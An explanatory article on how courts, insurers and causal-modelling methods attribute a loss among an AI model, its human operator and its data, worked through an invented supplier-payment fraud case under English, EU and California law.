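# Attributing a loss to the AI model, the human operator or the data

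## What has to be decided when a person and a model both contributed to a loss?

Many decisions in organisations now involve both a person and an AI model. Software scores a loan application and a bank employee approves it, or a program marks a spot on a scan and a radiologist decides what it is. When such a decision causes a loss, the people who suffer it may blame the model, the person who used it or the data the model worked from. Attribution means choosing among these explanations and, where more than one holds, deciding how much weight each deserves. Courts have to do this before they award damages, and insurers before they pay a claim. Lawyers and computer scientists have developed separate methods for it, which can give different answers on the same facts.

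### From data to outcome

In a mixed decision pipeline, data feeds a model, the model produces an output, and a person acts on that output or fails to stop it. The operator is the person who uses, reviews or can override the output in a given case. The deployer is the organisation that puts the model to use and employs or instructs the operator. The developer is the organisation that built or supplied the model. Real supply chains are longer. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* lists data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting companies, users and affected third parties.

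In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) describe a decision pipeline with four variables: the input data X, the model's output M, the human reviewer's judgment H and the final decision Y. When the model is confident, M determines Y without human review. When it is uncertain, the case goes to the reviewer, who considers both X and M. Because M is itself based on X, a reviewer who only compares the two has not made an independent check.

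Pipelines differ in how much the person can do. Sometimes the model only advises and the operator decides. Sometimes the output takes effect unless the operator stops it, as when a fraud filter releases every payment that nobody objects to. In other cases the operator supervises a running system and steps in when something looks wrong. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify these arrangements by what the person's response can change. Under "trivial monitoring" the person can only let the machine finish or halt it, as when a route planner presents one route to accept or reject. Under "endpoint action" the person makes one real choice after the machine has done its work, such as picking from several routes. In "involved interaction" the two hand the work back and forth, as when the planner and the driver work out the trip together from the start.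 More exchange gives the person more influence, but Chiodo and colleagues argue that it also makes a failure harder to trace, because it obscures which human or machine step had the most effect.

A pipeline's official description can be wrong about who makes the decisions. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS) warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that a tool meant to support decisions can end up making them. It gives the example of police in Durham, England, who in 2017 introduced a program that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody but frequently followed the rating. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without checking it enough or to miss what it does not flag.

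Human supervision can be just as limited. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed a pedestrian who was crossing the road. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, misclassified them for the next 4.1 seconds, and first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver had been looking down, allegedly at a phone. The driver, not the company, was held criminally liable.

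Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, distinguish role responsibility, which comes from holding a position in the pipeline, from causal responsibility, which comes from making a difference to its results. They measure causal responsibility as H(A|M)/H(A), where A is the operator's action, M is the model's output and H is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of uncertainty about the operator's action that remains once the output is known. It is 1 if the operator acts independently of the model and 0 if the output fully determines the action. Douer and Meyer conclude that when a system is far more capable than its operator, the operator's causal responsibility will be small, whatever their formal role. But the ratio is an average over many decisions, so an operator who scores close to zero over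 a year may still have been the only person able to stop one particular payment.

A loss can also have causes other than the model, the operator and the data. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish failures of the machine, the workflow, the interface between machine and person, the person, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws or workplace demands. An operator who misses an error because the screen hid it, or because the schedule allowed ten seconds per case, looks careless in the log. Whoever designed the screen or set the schedule needs to fix the problem, and may also be to blame for the loss.

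### A payment-fraud case

The following case and its figures are invented, but the type of fraud is common. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates a colleague or business partner to redirect money. IC3, the FBI's centre for complaints about internet crime, put the losses for 2025 at $3 billion, and a 2026 survey by AFP, an association of finance professionals, found that the fraud had affected 74% of organisations in 2025. Finextra's *New treasury pro survey shows fraud's penetration into US financial services* describes a survey in which 60% of respondents reported one variant, a false request to change a supplier's bank details.

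A payments processor pays suppliers on behalf of its clients and uses a model bought from a vendor to screen changes to the suppliers' bank details. A fraudster poses as a supplier and asks for payment into a new account. The processor's own record wrongly marks that account as verified. The model clears the payment, though a carefully built model would have flagged it despite the record. The processor's rules require the operator to call the supplier back before releasing the money. The operator skips the call, and a client loses $900,000.

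The model wrongly cleared the payment because the record contained a false entry and the model was carelessly built. Correcting either defect would have made the model flag the payment. The table shows the chance that this fraudulent request ends in the loss under different conditions.

| Condition | Probability of the loss |
|---|---|
| The model wrongly clears the payment; usual checking | 0.80 |
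| There is no model | 0.45 |
| The model flags the payment; usual checking | 0.05 |
| The model wrongly clears the payment; the operator calls back | 0.02 |
| The model flags the payment; the operator calls back | 0 |

"Usual checking" means what the processor's operators ordinarily do after seeing the output, which may be less than the required call-back. A wrong clearance leaves the client worse off than having no model at all, as one would expect if people check less after a clearance. Even after a wrong clearance, a call-back removes nearly all of the danger.

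### Cause, fault, liability and cover

Deciding who is to blame for the $900,000 loss means answering four separate questions: what caused it, who was at fault, who must pay, and whose insurer pays.

Cause is about what made a difference to the outcome, while fault is about whether someone took less care than the situation required. Either can occur without the other. If the clerk who marked the account as verified had followed every rule but been deceived by a flawless forgery, the false entry would still have helped to cause the loss, but the clerk would not have been at fault. If the fraudster had also taken over the supplier's telephone line, skipping the call-back would still have broken the rules, but making the call would not have prevented the loss.

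The party at fault is not always the one liable to pay. As Whittaker explains, an employer can owe compensation for an employee's wrongful use of AI without having done anything wrong itself, so the processor is likely to have to pay for the operator's mistake. English law also recognises non-delegable duties, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), whoever owes such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that an AI system causes in breach of it, even after taking every care in adopting the system. Contracts can also change who bears the loss. For example, if a contract caps the developer's liability to the processor at a year's licence fees, the processor may recover very little even if the model is found to have been badly built.

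The model cannot pay for the loss because it is not a legal person. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body whose statements on English law do not bind courts, started from this point in its July 2026 statement. Responsibility therefore has to fall on the people and companies that develop, deploy and use AI, as Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains. Someone who blames the model must bring a claim against the developer, for how it built the model, or against the deployer, for how it chose, tested and supervised it. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports from the same statement that a claim against the developer is more likely to succeed the more the system can do without human input. California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified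 or used an AI system from arguing in defence that it caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

In the payment case, this means that two organisations answer for the three possible causes. The developer answers for the model, and the processor answers for both the operator and the record, which it kept itself. The client may therefore not care whether the record or the skipped call did more harm. The processor and the developer will care a good deal about how much of the loss is attributed to those two together rather than to the model.

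Whether insurance covers the loss depends on the wording of the policy, which may draw distinctions that play no part in deciding cause or fault. The insurer Chubb, in *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, maps typical AI losses to the policies likely to respond. Payment fraud with spoofed supplier details falls first under crime insurance and then perhaps under cyber insurance. Disputes arise over whether it counts as "computer fraud" and over the lower limits for social engineering, the deception of staff. If an AI tool generates a payment to the wrong beneficiary, the dispute is over whether this was fraud or error, and many crime policies do not cover pure error. The invented case has features of both fraud and error. A client's claim against the processor may instead fall under a technology errors and omissions policy, which covers claims that a technology product or service failed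 and cost a client money. Chubb also advises buyers to ask whether the controls an underwriter expects, such as call-backs, will be warranties, which are promises the cover depends on. If the processor had promised to make call-backs, the skipped call could endanger its cover even if a court put most of the blame on the developer.

### Three approaches to attribution

The but-for test is the law's usual starting point. Something is a cause of a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. The test is applied to each candidate separately, by asking whether the client would have kept its money if the record had been right, if the model had been better built, or if the operator had called. Several candidates can pass, and the test does not rank them. It also needs a baseline, the alternative with which one compares what happened. For the model, the table lists two very different baselines,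 a correct output and no model at all. Freshfields notes that an AI system may also be too opaque for anyone to establish what would have happened otherwise. English courts do not always insist on the test. Mishcon de Reya explains that where several parties each breached a duty and no single breach was necessary or sufficient for the harm, it may be enough that a party made a material contribution to the damage.

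Formal counterfactual analysis turns the same idea into a calculation. The analyst writes an equation for each step of the pipeline, including the chance events that affect it. The result is a structural causal model. The analyst then changes one step and computes what follows. Qi and colleagues define the blameworthiness of an action a, compared with a reference action a′, as

δ(a, a′) = max{0, P(loss | a) − P(loss | a′)}.

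An action is blameworthy to the extent that it makes the loss more probable than the reference action, a′, would have, with a minimum of zero. This gives a degree of blame, whereas the but-for test gives a yes-or-no answer. It still requires choosing a baseline, which here is a′. Qi and colleagues use people deciding alone as the baseline for a system in which a model decides some cases and refers others to a person. For a specific bad outcome, they judge the AI by what it should have taken into account, so a calculation that looks purely causal also includes a standard of conduct.

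Proportional approaches divide the loss into shares that add up to the whole. Courts call this apportionment and usually work with percentages of fault. In an example that Mishcon de Reya takes from the taskforce, a driver who knowingly follows an AI-planned route through serious and avoidable hazards would probably recover less than the full damages. Shares can also rest on something other than fault. Chiodo and colleagues point to English litigation over mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, in which workers had inhaled fibres while working for several employers and nobody could show whose fibres had done the damage. In 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it was responsible for. The Shapley value, from game theory, gives each party its average contribution to the joint result over all the orders in which the parties could be added. Qi and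 colleagues object that it tends to assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a task, which may not match people's sense of who is responsible. A court's 30% would reflect how badly a party behaved, whereas a Shapley share of 30% would reflect how much the result changed when that party joined.

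## Can the model be a legal cause when a person approved its output?

A person's approval does not by itself stop a model from being a legal cause of a loss. A court first asks whether the loss would have happened without the earlier wrong, which lawyers call factual cause. It then asks whether a later event, such as the approval, broke the link between that wrong and the loss, which is the question of legal cause. Since nobody can sue a model, both questions concern the conduct of the people and companies behind it.

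The most detailed guide for English law is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms of July 2026, which runs to 130 pages according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. It does not bind courts, and Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) quotes its warning against relying on it in any particular circumstances. It may still carry weight because few cases on AI harm have reached the courts, and English judges adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, as Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes.

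### Would the loss have happened anyway?

In a negligence claim, the but-for test compares what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had taken reasonable care. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) explains that the claimant must show what would probably have happened with that care. The comparison therefore depends on what the defendant allegedly did wrong. If the developer allegedly built the model carelessly, the comparison is with a carefully built model rather than with having no model.

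The claimant must prove causation on the balance of probabilities, which means showing that proper care would more likely than not have prevented the loss. English courts generally treat this as all or nothing, so a claimant who shows a 51% chance has proved causation in full.

Of 100 fraudulent requests like the one that cost the processor's client $900,000, 80 would end in a loss if the model wrongly cleared them, and 5 would if it flagged them. Even if all 5 are among the 80, flagging would have prevented the other 75 losses, or 94% of the 80. The table repeats the calculation for each alleged wrong.

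| Alleged wrong | What should have happened | Losses per 100 requests in that case | Minimum share of the 80 losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The processor kept a false entry in its record | The entry is correct and the model flags the payment | 5 | 94% |
| The developer built the model carelessly | A better model flags the payment despite the entry | 5 | 94% |
| The operator skipped the call-back | The operator calls the supplier | 2 | 98% |
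| The processor used a model at all | There is no model | 45 | 44% |

The record, the model and the operator all pass easily, so a developer that proves the skipped call was a cause has not ruled out its model as another. The percentages are not shares of responsibility. The first three add up to 286% because a loss that needed all three failures counts as avoidable three times. The operator's figure is slightly higher because a call would have stopped the fraud a little more reliably than a flag, but this does not make the skipped call a bigger cause. The first two rows assume that operators would have reacted to a flag in their usual way, which must be proved separately.

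The last row shows how much the result depends on the allegation. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) says a court may have to consider whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. If the client complains that the processor should not have used a model, as many as 45 of the 80 losses might have happened anyway. The claim could then fail, although the same model passes the test when the complaint is about how the developer built it.

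### When nobody can reconstruct the alternative

Lawyers disagree about how much AI's opacity complicates the but-for test. Bathaee warned in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* that causation was one of the legal doctrines most likely to fail, because it developed around human conduct and machine-learning algorithms do not work like people. The taskforce thinks opacity can make a cause difficult to prove, but no more difficult than in other fields where courts already manage.

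HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* reports that the taskforce separated gaps in the evidence from limits of science in its January 2026 draft. Gaps arise when someone has destroyed the relevant material or never collected it. If the defendant's own breach created the gap, a court can judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere traces this approach to *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company*, a 2010 Court of Appeal decision. The approach could help a claimant where a developer should have recorded certain inputs, or a professional should have recorded a decision about whether an output was reliable, but did not.

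Experts can sometimes fill the gap by experiment. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails. In the payment fraud, an expert could correct the false entry and run the model again. The claim that the developer built the model carelessly is harder to test this way, because a carefully built version may never have existed. Experts would have to agree on what model a competent developer would have produced and whether that model would have caught this request.

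Sometimes even complete records could not settle causation. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), one of the asbestos cases mentioned earlier, the House of Lords made an exception for this problem and accepted proof that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that courts might also relax the test where the "black box" nature of AI makes the right comparison impossible. But A&O Shearman points out that courts have not yet applied the exception outside personal injury. A client that had lost money would therefore be asking them to extend it.

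### When several wrongs combine

The but-for test can also fail when everyone knows what happened. If several parties did wrong and the harm would still have occurred had any one of them acted properly, each can argue that its own conduct made no difference. The material contribution rule, introduced earlier, deals with this problem.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) reports the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by human employees and the other by an AI system. Each negligently discharges the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a limit. If it took both discharges to exceed the limit, each plant would pass the but-for test anyway, since the river would have stayed below the limit if either had discharged nothing. The material contribution rule matters when the pollution would exceed the limit even without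 one of the plants. If three plants each discharged 60% of what the river can absorb, any two would exceed the limit, so each could truthfully argue that the other two would have done the damage without it. The but-for test would excuse all three, whereas under the material contribution rule a court could hold all three liable.

Mandagere adds that the rule applies only when there are several wrongdoers and the damage would not have happened but for their combined actions. According to Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, courts have so far used the rule mainly in cases of industrial disease and clinical negligence, though it arguably applies generally. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not cover harm from AI.

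The client does not need the rule in the payment case, because each of the three failures passes the ordinary test. That would change if the fraud succeeded whenever any two of the three safeguards failed. The developer could then argue that the false entry and the skipped call would have caused the loss even if its model had not failed, and the client would have to rely on material contribution to hold the developer liable.

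### When an approval breaks the chain

A factual cause can still be too remote to be a legal cause. The loss must be of a kind that the defendant could have foreseen, which is easy to show here because a fraud screen is meant to prevent payments to fraudsters. There must also be no intervening act, meaning a later act that breaks the legal link between the earlier wrong and the loss. Here, a crime, the model's clearance of the payment and the operator's release of the money all came between the developer's careless work and the client's loss.

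A crime often breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields reports that the taskforce draws a comparison with a knife manufacturer, which is not generally liable when a criminal uses its product to injure someone. A developer or deployer is likewise unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses its AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. But the fraudster did not misuse the model. The model's purpose was to stop people like him, so it would be strange if his crime excused the company that sold it.

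The developer might argue instead that the model's own behaviour broke the chain of causation, because nobody had programmed this particular clearance. In its draft, the taskforce considered whether behaviour a system has newly learned could count as an intervening event, as an extreme natural event sometimes does. HSF Kramer reports that the taskforce expected courts to be slow to accept this, since policy favours finding some legal person liable. The final text, according to Mandagere, compares an autonomous AI with a child, whose acts do not usually break the chain even when they are deliberate. The taskforce concludes that developers and deployers are "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable, and wrongly clearing a payment is an easily foreseeable mistake for a fraud screen.

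These comparisons do not settle the legal effect of the operator's approval, because the operator is neither a criminal nor a child. English courts generally do not excuse a wrongdoer merely because someone else was foreseeably careless afterwards. Later conduct is more likely to break the chain of causation when it is deliberate, reckless or far outside what anyone would expect.

According to A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's view, the developer of a tool for reading radiology scans may owe a duty of care if it knew or should have known that errors were likely to exist, to be hard for radiologists to detect, and to cause harm. On that reasoning, the developer had to take care partly because radiologists might miss errors, so it can hardly treat a radiologist's failure to notice one as an unexpected intervening event.

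The operator's failure to call the supplier in the payment case also looks foreseeable, because a company that sells fraud screens should anticipate automation bias. The skipped call would therefore probably not break the chain of causation. The answer would be different if the operator had called, heard from the supplier that its bank details had not changed, and released the money anyway. The operator would then have known what the model had failed to detect, so the model's mistake would no longer explain the decision.

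Between these extremes, much depends on what the developer told the processor and what the operator could see. It helps the developer to have told the processor to call the supplier regardless of the model's output, but it helps less if the developer knew that customers ignored this instruction, or marketed the model as a way to make fewer calls. Pinsent Masons quotes the taskforce's view that liability for autonomous acts will depend partly on the supervision that someone exercised or should have exercised. But supervision has to be possible, and the Uber test car described earlier warned its driver too late for a considered response.

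It may also be reasonable to approve a wrong output. Clyde & Co describes a clinician who was right to use an AI tool but received a wrong output, and whose patient suffered harm. The claim against the clinician is then likely to fail because the clinician breached no duty, and the patient has to consider whoever developed or supplied the tool. Such an approval is unlikely to count as an intervening act, since the user did what the developer intended users to do.

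### Who can claim against whom

Even if the developer's carelessness passes both stages, the client may be unable to sue the developer. The client has lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. HSF Kramer explains that, for such economic loss, the law of negligence requires a special relationship in which one party has assumed responsibility to the other. The client may never have dealt with the developer, so it would more naturally sue the processor, which could then claim against the developer under their contract.

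The processor may also be able to use the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, which allows a party that is liable for some damage to recover part of the cost from anyone else who is liable for the same damage. But if the developer owed the client no duty, the processor cannot use the Act and can rely only on its contract.

A careless approval that did not break the chain of causation can still reduce a claimant's damages. According to the passage that Pinsent Masons quotes, contributory negligence allows a court to reduce damages, though never to nothing, where the claimant's own fault contributed to the harm. The taskforce's examples include users who ignore a system's warnings or fail to step in when errors first appear. The client did nothing wrong, so the skipped call does not reduce the client's claim against the processor. When the processor claims against the developer, its operator's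 lapse can reduce its damages.

Where the defendant owes a non-delegable duty, as an NHS trust does to its patients, the victim does not have to work out whether the model or the operator went wrong. The trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer of a defective tool, and can only seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe such duties as rare and list prisons, care homes and schools as other settings where they arise, so a payments processor probably does not owe one.

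### The European Union's presumptions

Under English negligence law, the claimant must prove the causal link. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, makes this easier for some claimants. Liability under the directive depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. Article 4 counts software as a product, so a model can qualify even when it is not part of a machine. The English equivalent, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, probably covers AI only when it is part of a physical product.

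Article 10 begins with the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Article 9 requires the defendant to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate, once the claimant has presented enough to make the claim plausible. Courts can protect trade secrets, and they can order the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters when the evidence is a model's logs or test results. The defendant can request evidence it needs from the claimant on similar terms.

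Article 10(2) requires the court to presume that the product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the type of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm. Under Article 10(3), once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it. Article 10(4) covers claimants who still face excessive difficulties after disclosure, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The court must presume a defect if they show that one is likely, and the same applies to a causal link.

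Under Article 13, the most important rule for a mixed decision pipeline, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act or omission also caused the damage. Suppose a defective scan reader misses a tumour and a hospital radiologist carelessly approves the result. The radiologist is a third party, so the developer may have to compensate the patient in full and then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. A court may still reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person, or someone for whom that person is responsible, was at fault. Article 13 also applies only if the defect was a cause of the damage, so the developer can argue that it was not.

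None of this helps the client who lost $900,000. Under Article 7, courts must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, which describes the fraud screen well. But Article 5 gives only natural persons a right to compensation, so a company has no claim. Article 6 also limits the damage to death and personal injury, harm to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Financial losses count only if they result from one of these, so an individual who lost only money in the same fraud would have no claim either.

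Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Under the text as the EU corrected it in May 2026, the directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive. On 5 December 2026, the new directive therefore did not yet cover any AI model. If a member state is late, its claimants will have to wait for the national law that implements the directive, because a directive does not by itself impose obligations on private companies.

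Presumptions may lead a court to blame a sound model. A missed tumour could result from a defective scan reader, or from a tired radiologist using a good one. If the technology is too complex for the patient to examine, a court may have to presume a defect that never existed. EU law accepted a similar risk before the directive. Mondaq's *Defective by design* recounts that in 2017 the Court of Justice allowed national courts to find both defect and causation in vaccine-injury cases without scientific consensus, if the indications were serious, specific and consistent.

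The usual reply is that Article 10(5) lets the defendant rebut each of these presumptions, and that the developer of a sound model is likely to have test results that could clear it, while the patient has nothing comparable. This is a good answer when the records exist, but it is weaker when even the developer cannot explain the output, or when only the hospital knows what the radiologist saw on the screen. In those cases the developer may pay because nobody can find out what happened.

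The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, but the EU later dropped it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Liability Directive Executive Summary* describes the directive's scope as damage caused by an AI system's output, or by the absence of one. If a claimant proved the defendant's fault and met some further conditions, courts would have presumed that the fault led to the output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage, the link that a person's approval puts in doubt. Recital 15 also excluded cases in which the AI only gave information or advice and a person then made the decision, on the grounds that such damage can be traced to a human act. That exclusion would probably have covered the case of the payment operator, who had to decide whether to release the money.

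### California's bar on blaming the machine

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, deals with the argument that the AI acted on its own. The legislative analysis published by CalMatters (2025) connects this argument with intervening causes. American tort law can release a defendant from liability when an independent force breaks the causal chain, and a developer might present its AI's decision as such a force. The legislature acted even though the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had used this defence successfully.

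The analysis gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars without properly testing how it handles construction zones. A car meets an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping and injures a pedestrian. Under AB 316, the claim succeeds if the pedestrian proves flaws in design or testing, whatever the AI "decided" at the closure.

TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability because it would remove arguments about foreseeability, careful design and user error. The version before the California Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2025 contained only the bar itself, but the committee answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element of their case and that defendants could present rebuttal evidence. In September the legislature wrote this protection into the final text, which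 expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of any other person or entity.

If the payment case arose in California, AB 316 would bar the developer from arguing in its defense that the model had cleared the payment on its own. The developer could still argue that the false entry caused the clearance, that nobody could have foreseen that the operator would release the money without a call, or that the processor should bear part of the loss because of the skipped call.

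## How do causal models treat several causes of one loss?

In the payment case, the false record, the carelessly built model and the skipped call-back all pass the but-for test. Causal models count all three as causes too. They also identify causes of losses for which the but-for test finds none, and some assign each cause a number. The number measures how close that cause came to being decisive by itself, not its share of the $900,000.

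### The payment case as equations

The structural causal models introduced earlier consist of variables and the equations that link them. Five variables are enough for the payment case, each with the value 1 for yes and 0 for no: the record is wrong (R), the model is flawed (F), the model clears the payment (C), the operator skips the call-back (S) and the client loses the money (L). Two equations connect them, with ∧ meaning "and":

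C = R ∧ F

L = C ∧ S

The AI model clears the payment if the record is wrong and the model is flawed. The client loses the money if the AI model clears the payment and the operator makes no call.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) compares the equations in a causal model to assignments in a computer program, because they work in only one direction. A wrong record can lead the AI model to clear a payment, but forcing the AI model to clear a payment does not make the record wrong. An intervention fixes one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged.

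These equations leave out the probabilities given earlier, such as the 5% chance that the client loses the money even after a flag. Halpern prefers to keep the equations deterministic and put the uncertainty into background variables. One of these could represent whether this operator would have ignored a flag. Background variables cannot count as causes, just as investigators of a forest fire do not usually list oxygen among its causes.

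In the actual case R, F and S are all 1. Changing any one of them to 0 also makes L 0, so each is a but-for cause. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a factor's degree of responsibility as 1/(1+k), where k is the smallest number of other things that must change before the factor becomes decisive. Here nothing else has to change, so k is 0 and all three factors have degree 1. A factor that is not a cause has degree 0.

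The three degrees add up to 3, and the definition does not require them to add up to 1. Chockler and Halpern's main example is an election with eleven voters. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has degree 1, because any of them could have changed the result by switching. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter has degree 1/6.

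A causal model therefore does not divide a loss into shares when every cause in the chain was necessary. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) call such a situation diffusion of responsibility. Like the two waste plants described earlier, the developer and the processor could each have prevented the harm, and each can blame the other. The developer can truthfully argue that a call would have stopped the fraud, and the processor that a better model would have.

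### When the operator never read the output

Suppose instead that the operator released the payment before reading the model's output. The model had wrongly cleared the payment, so an operator who had waited to read the output would have released the money a minute later, still without calling. The early release therefore fails the but-for test. The clearance also fails it, because the money had gone before anyone could rely on the clearance. Yet it seems obvious that the early release caused the loss and the clearance did not.

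Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl handle preemption by adding variables that record whose rock hit the bottle.

The payment case needs a similar addition. Let E mean that the operator released the payment early. Two more variables record how the money left: through the early release (P) or in reliance on the clearance (Q). With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the equations become:

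P = E ∧ S

Q = C ∧ S ∧ ¬P

L = P ∨ Q

In this version P is 1 and Q is 0. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the analyst hold any variable at its actual value while changing the suspected cause. The money did not leave in reliance on the clearance, so the analyst may hold Q at 0. With Q held at 0, the client keeps the money if there is no early release, so the early release is a cause.

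The clearance fails this check because P stays at 1 whatever the model outputs. The false record and the flaw in the model also fail. Both were as bad as before, but neither contributed to this loss. The skipped call is still a but-for cause, because making the call would have blocked both routes.

The developer would then have a good answer to the claim that its model caused the loss, if someone can prove the order of events. Halpern compares the extra variables to evidence in a shooting, such as which side of the body the bullet entered. In the payment case, the evidence might be a log of when the operator opened the model's output.

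### When two causes were each enough

In another version, the operator did read the output, but a manager had also told staff, in a standing waiver (W), to release this supplier's payments without any checks. The clearance and the waiver were each enough to send the money out. If we treat the missing call as a background condition, the equation for the loss is L = C ∨ W. Removing either the clearance or the waiver alone would not have prevented the loss, so neither passes the but-for test.

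*Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals* (Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2013) describes a real siege in London in which three police marksmen shot a man dead. The post-mortem found wounds to the brain, heart and liver, each of which could have killed him. Under the but-for test, none of the three shots caused his death.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative from the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under his NESS test, a factor counts as a cause if it was a "necessary element of a sufficient set". The conditions in the set must have actually existed and together been enough for the outcome, but not enough without that factor. The clearance and the waiver both pass because each was enough for the loss by itself. The false record also passes because together with the flaw it was enough for the clearance, which was enough for the loss.

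The weak point of this account is the meaning of "sufficient". Halpern discusses Wright's example of Pamela, who drinks tea that Claire has poisoned but dies when David shoots her before the poison works. The poison and the drinking look sufficient for her death, which would make Claire's act a cause. Wright answers that they are sufficient only if Pamela was also alive when the poison took effect. Halpern objects that this condition adds nothing to sufficiency, because she dies either way. He also objects that one could keep adding conditions, such as the lack of an antidote, without end.

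Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, solves part of the problem by deriving sufficiency from the equations of a causal model. But in the original payment case, the repaired NESS test still gives the odd result that the operator's waiting to read the output was a cause of the loss, because an early release would have closed off the route through the clearance. Beckers removes such results by also requiring that the alternative action would not have led to the same outcome by the same route or a shortened version of it.

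Halpern and Pearl instead keep the but-for question but allow the analyst to ask it under changed circumstances. Under their definition, a factor is an actual cause if it meets three conditions:

- The factor and the outcome both occurred.
- Under some permitted set of circumstances, changing the factor would have changed the outcome.
- The factor contains nothing superfluous.

Their first two versions let the analyst suppose, subject to some restrictions, that there was no waiver. Whether the money leaves then depends on the clearance, so the clearance is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the waiver. Halpern's 2015 version lets the analyst hold things fixed only as they actually were, and the waiver did exist. Under this version, the clearance and the waiver together are the cause, and each is only part of it. Halpern considers this an advantage because it separates cases in which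 both factors were needed from cases in which either was enough. He also admits that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is right. But every but-for cause counts as a cause under all three versions, so the choice between them makes no difference to the original payment case.

Removing the waiver makes the clearance decisive. That is one change, so k is 1 and the clearance's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The waiver's degree is also 1/2. The table compares the three versions of the case.

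| Factor | Original case | Early release | Standing waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| False record | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Carelessly built model | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Skipped call-back | 1 | 1 | In the background |
| Early release | – | 1 or 1/2 | – |
| Manager's waiver | – | – | 1/2 |

The early release has two possible values because Chockler and Halpern allow disagreement about which alternatives are reasonable. Holding Q at 0 means imagining an operator who reads the clearance and makes no call, yet does not release the money. An analyst who rejects this as unrealistic has to change the clearance first, which gives 1/2.

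The three halves in the last column add up to more than one, so they are not an equal split. Two pairs of changes would have prevented the loss: correcting the record and withdrawing the waiver, or improving the model and withdrawing the waiver. The waiver is in both pairs, which suggests that it mattered more. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticises the formula because it depends only on the size of the smallest combination, not on how many combinations a party belongs to.

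A degree of 1/2 also does not mean that a party owes $450,000. Chockler and Halpern point out that under American rules on joint and several liability, a victim may recover the full amount from one wrongdoer even if another was also a cause. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure.

### What each party should have known

Degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew, so Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame. It is the average of a person's degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which, the marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has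 a degree of blame of 1/10.

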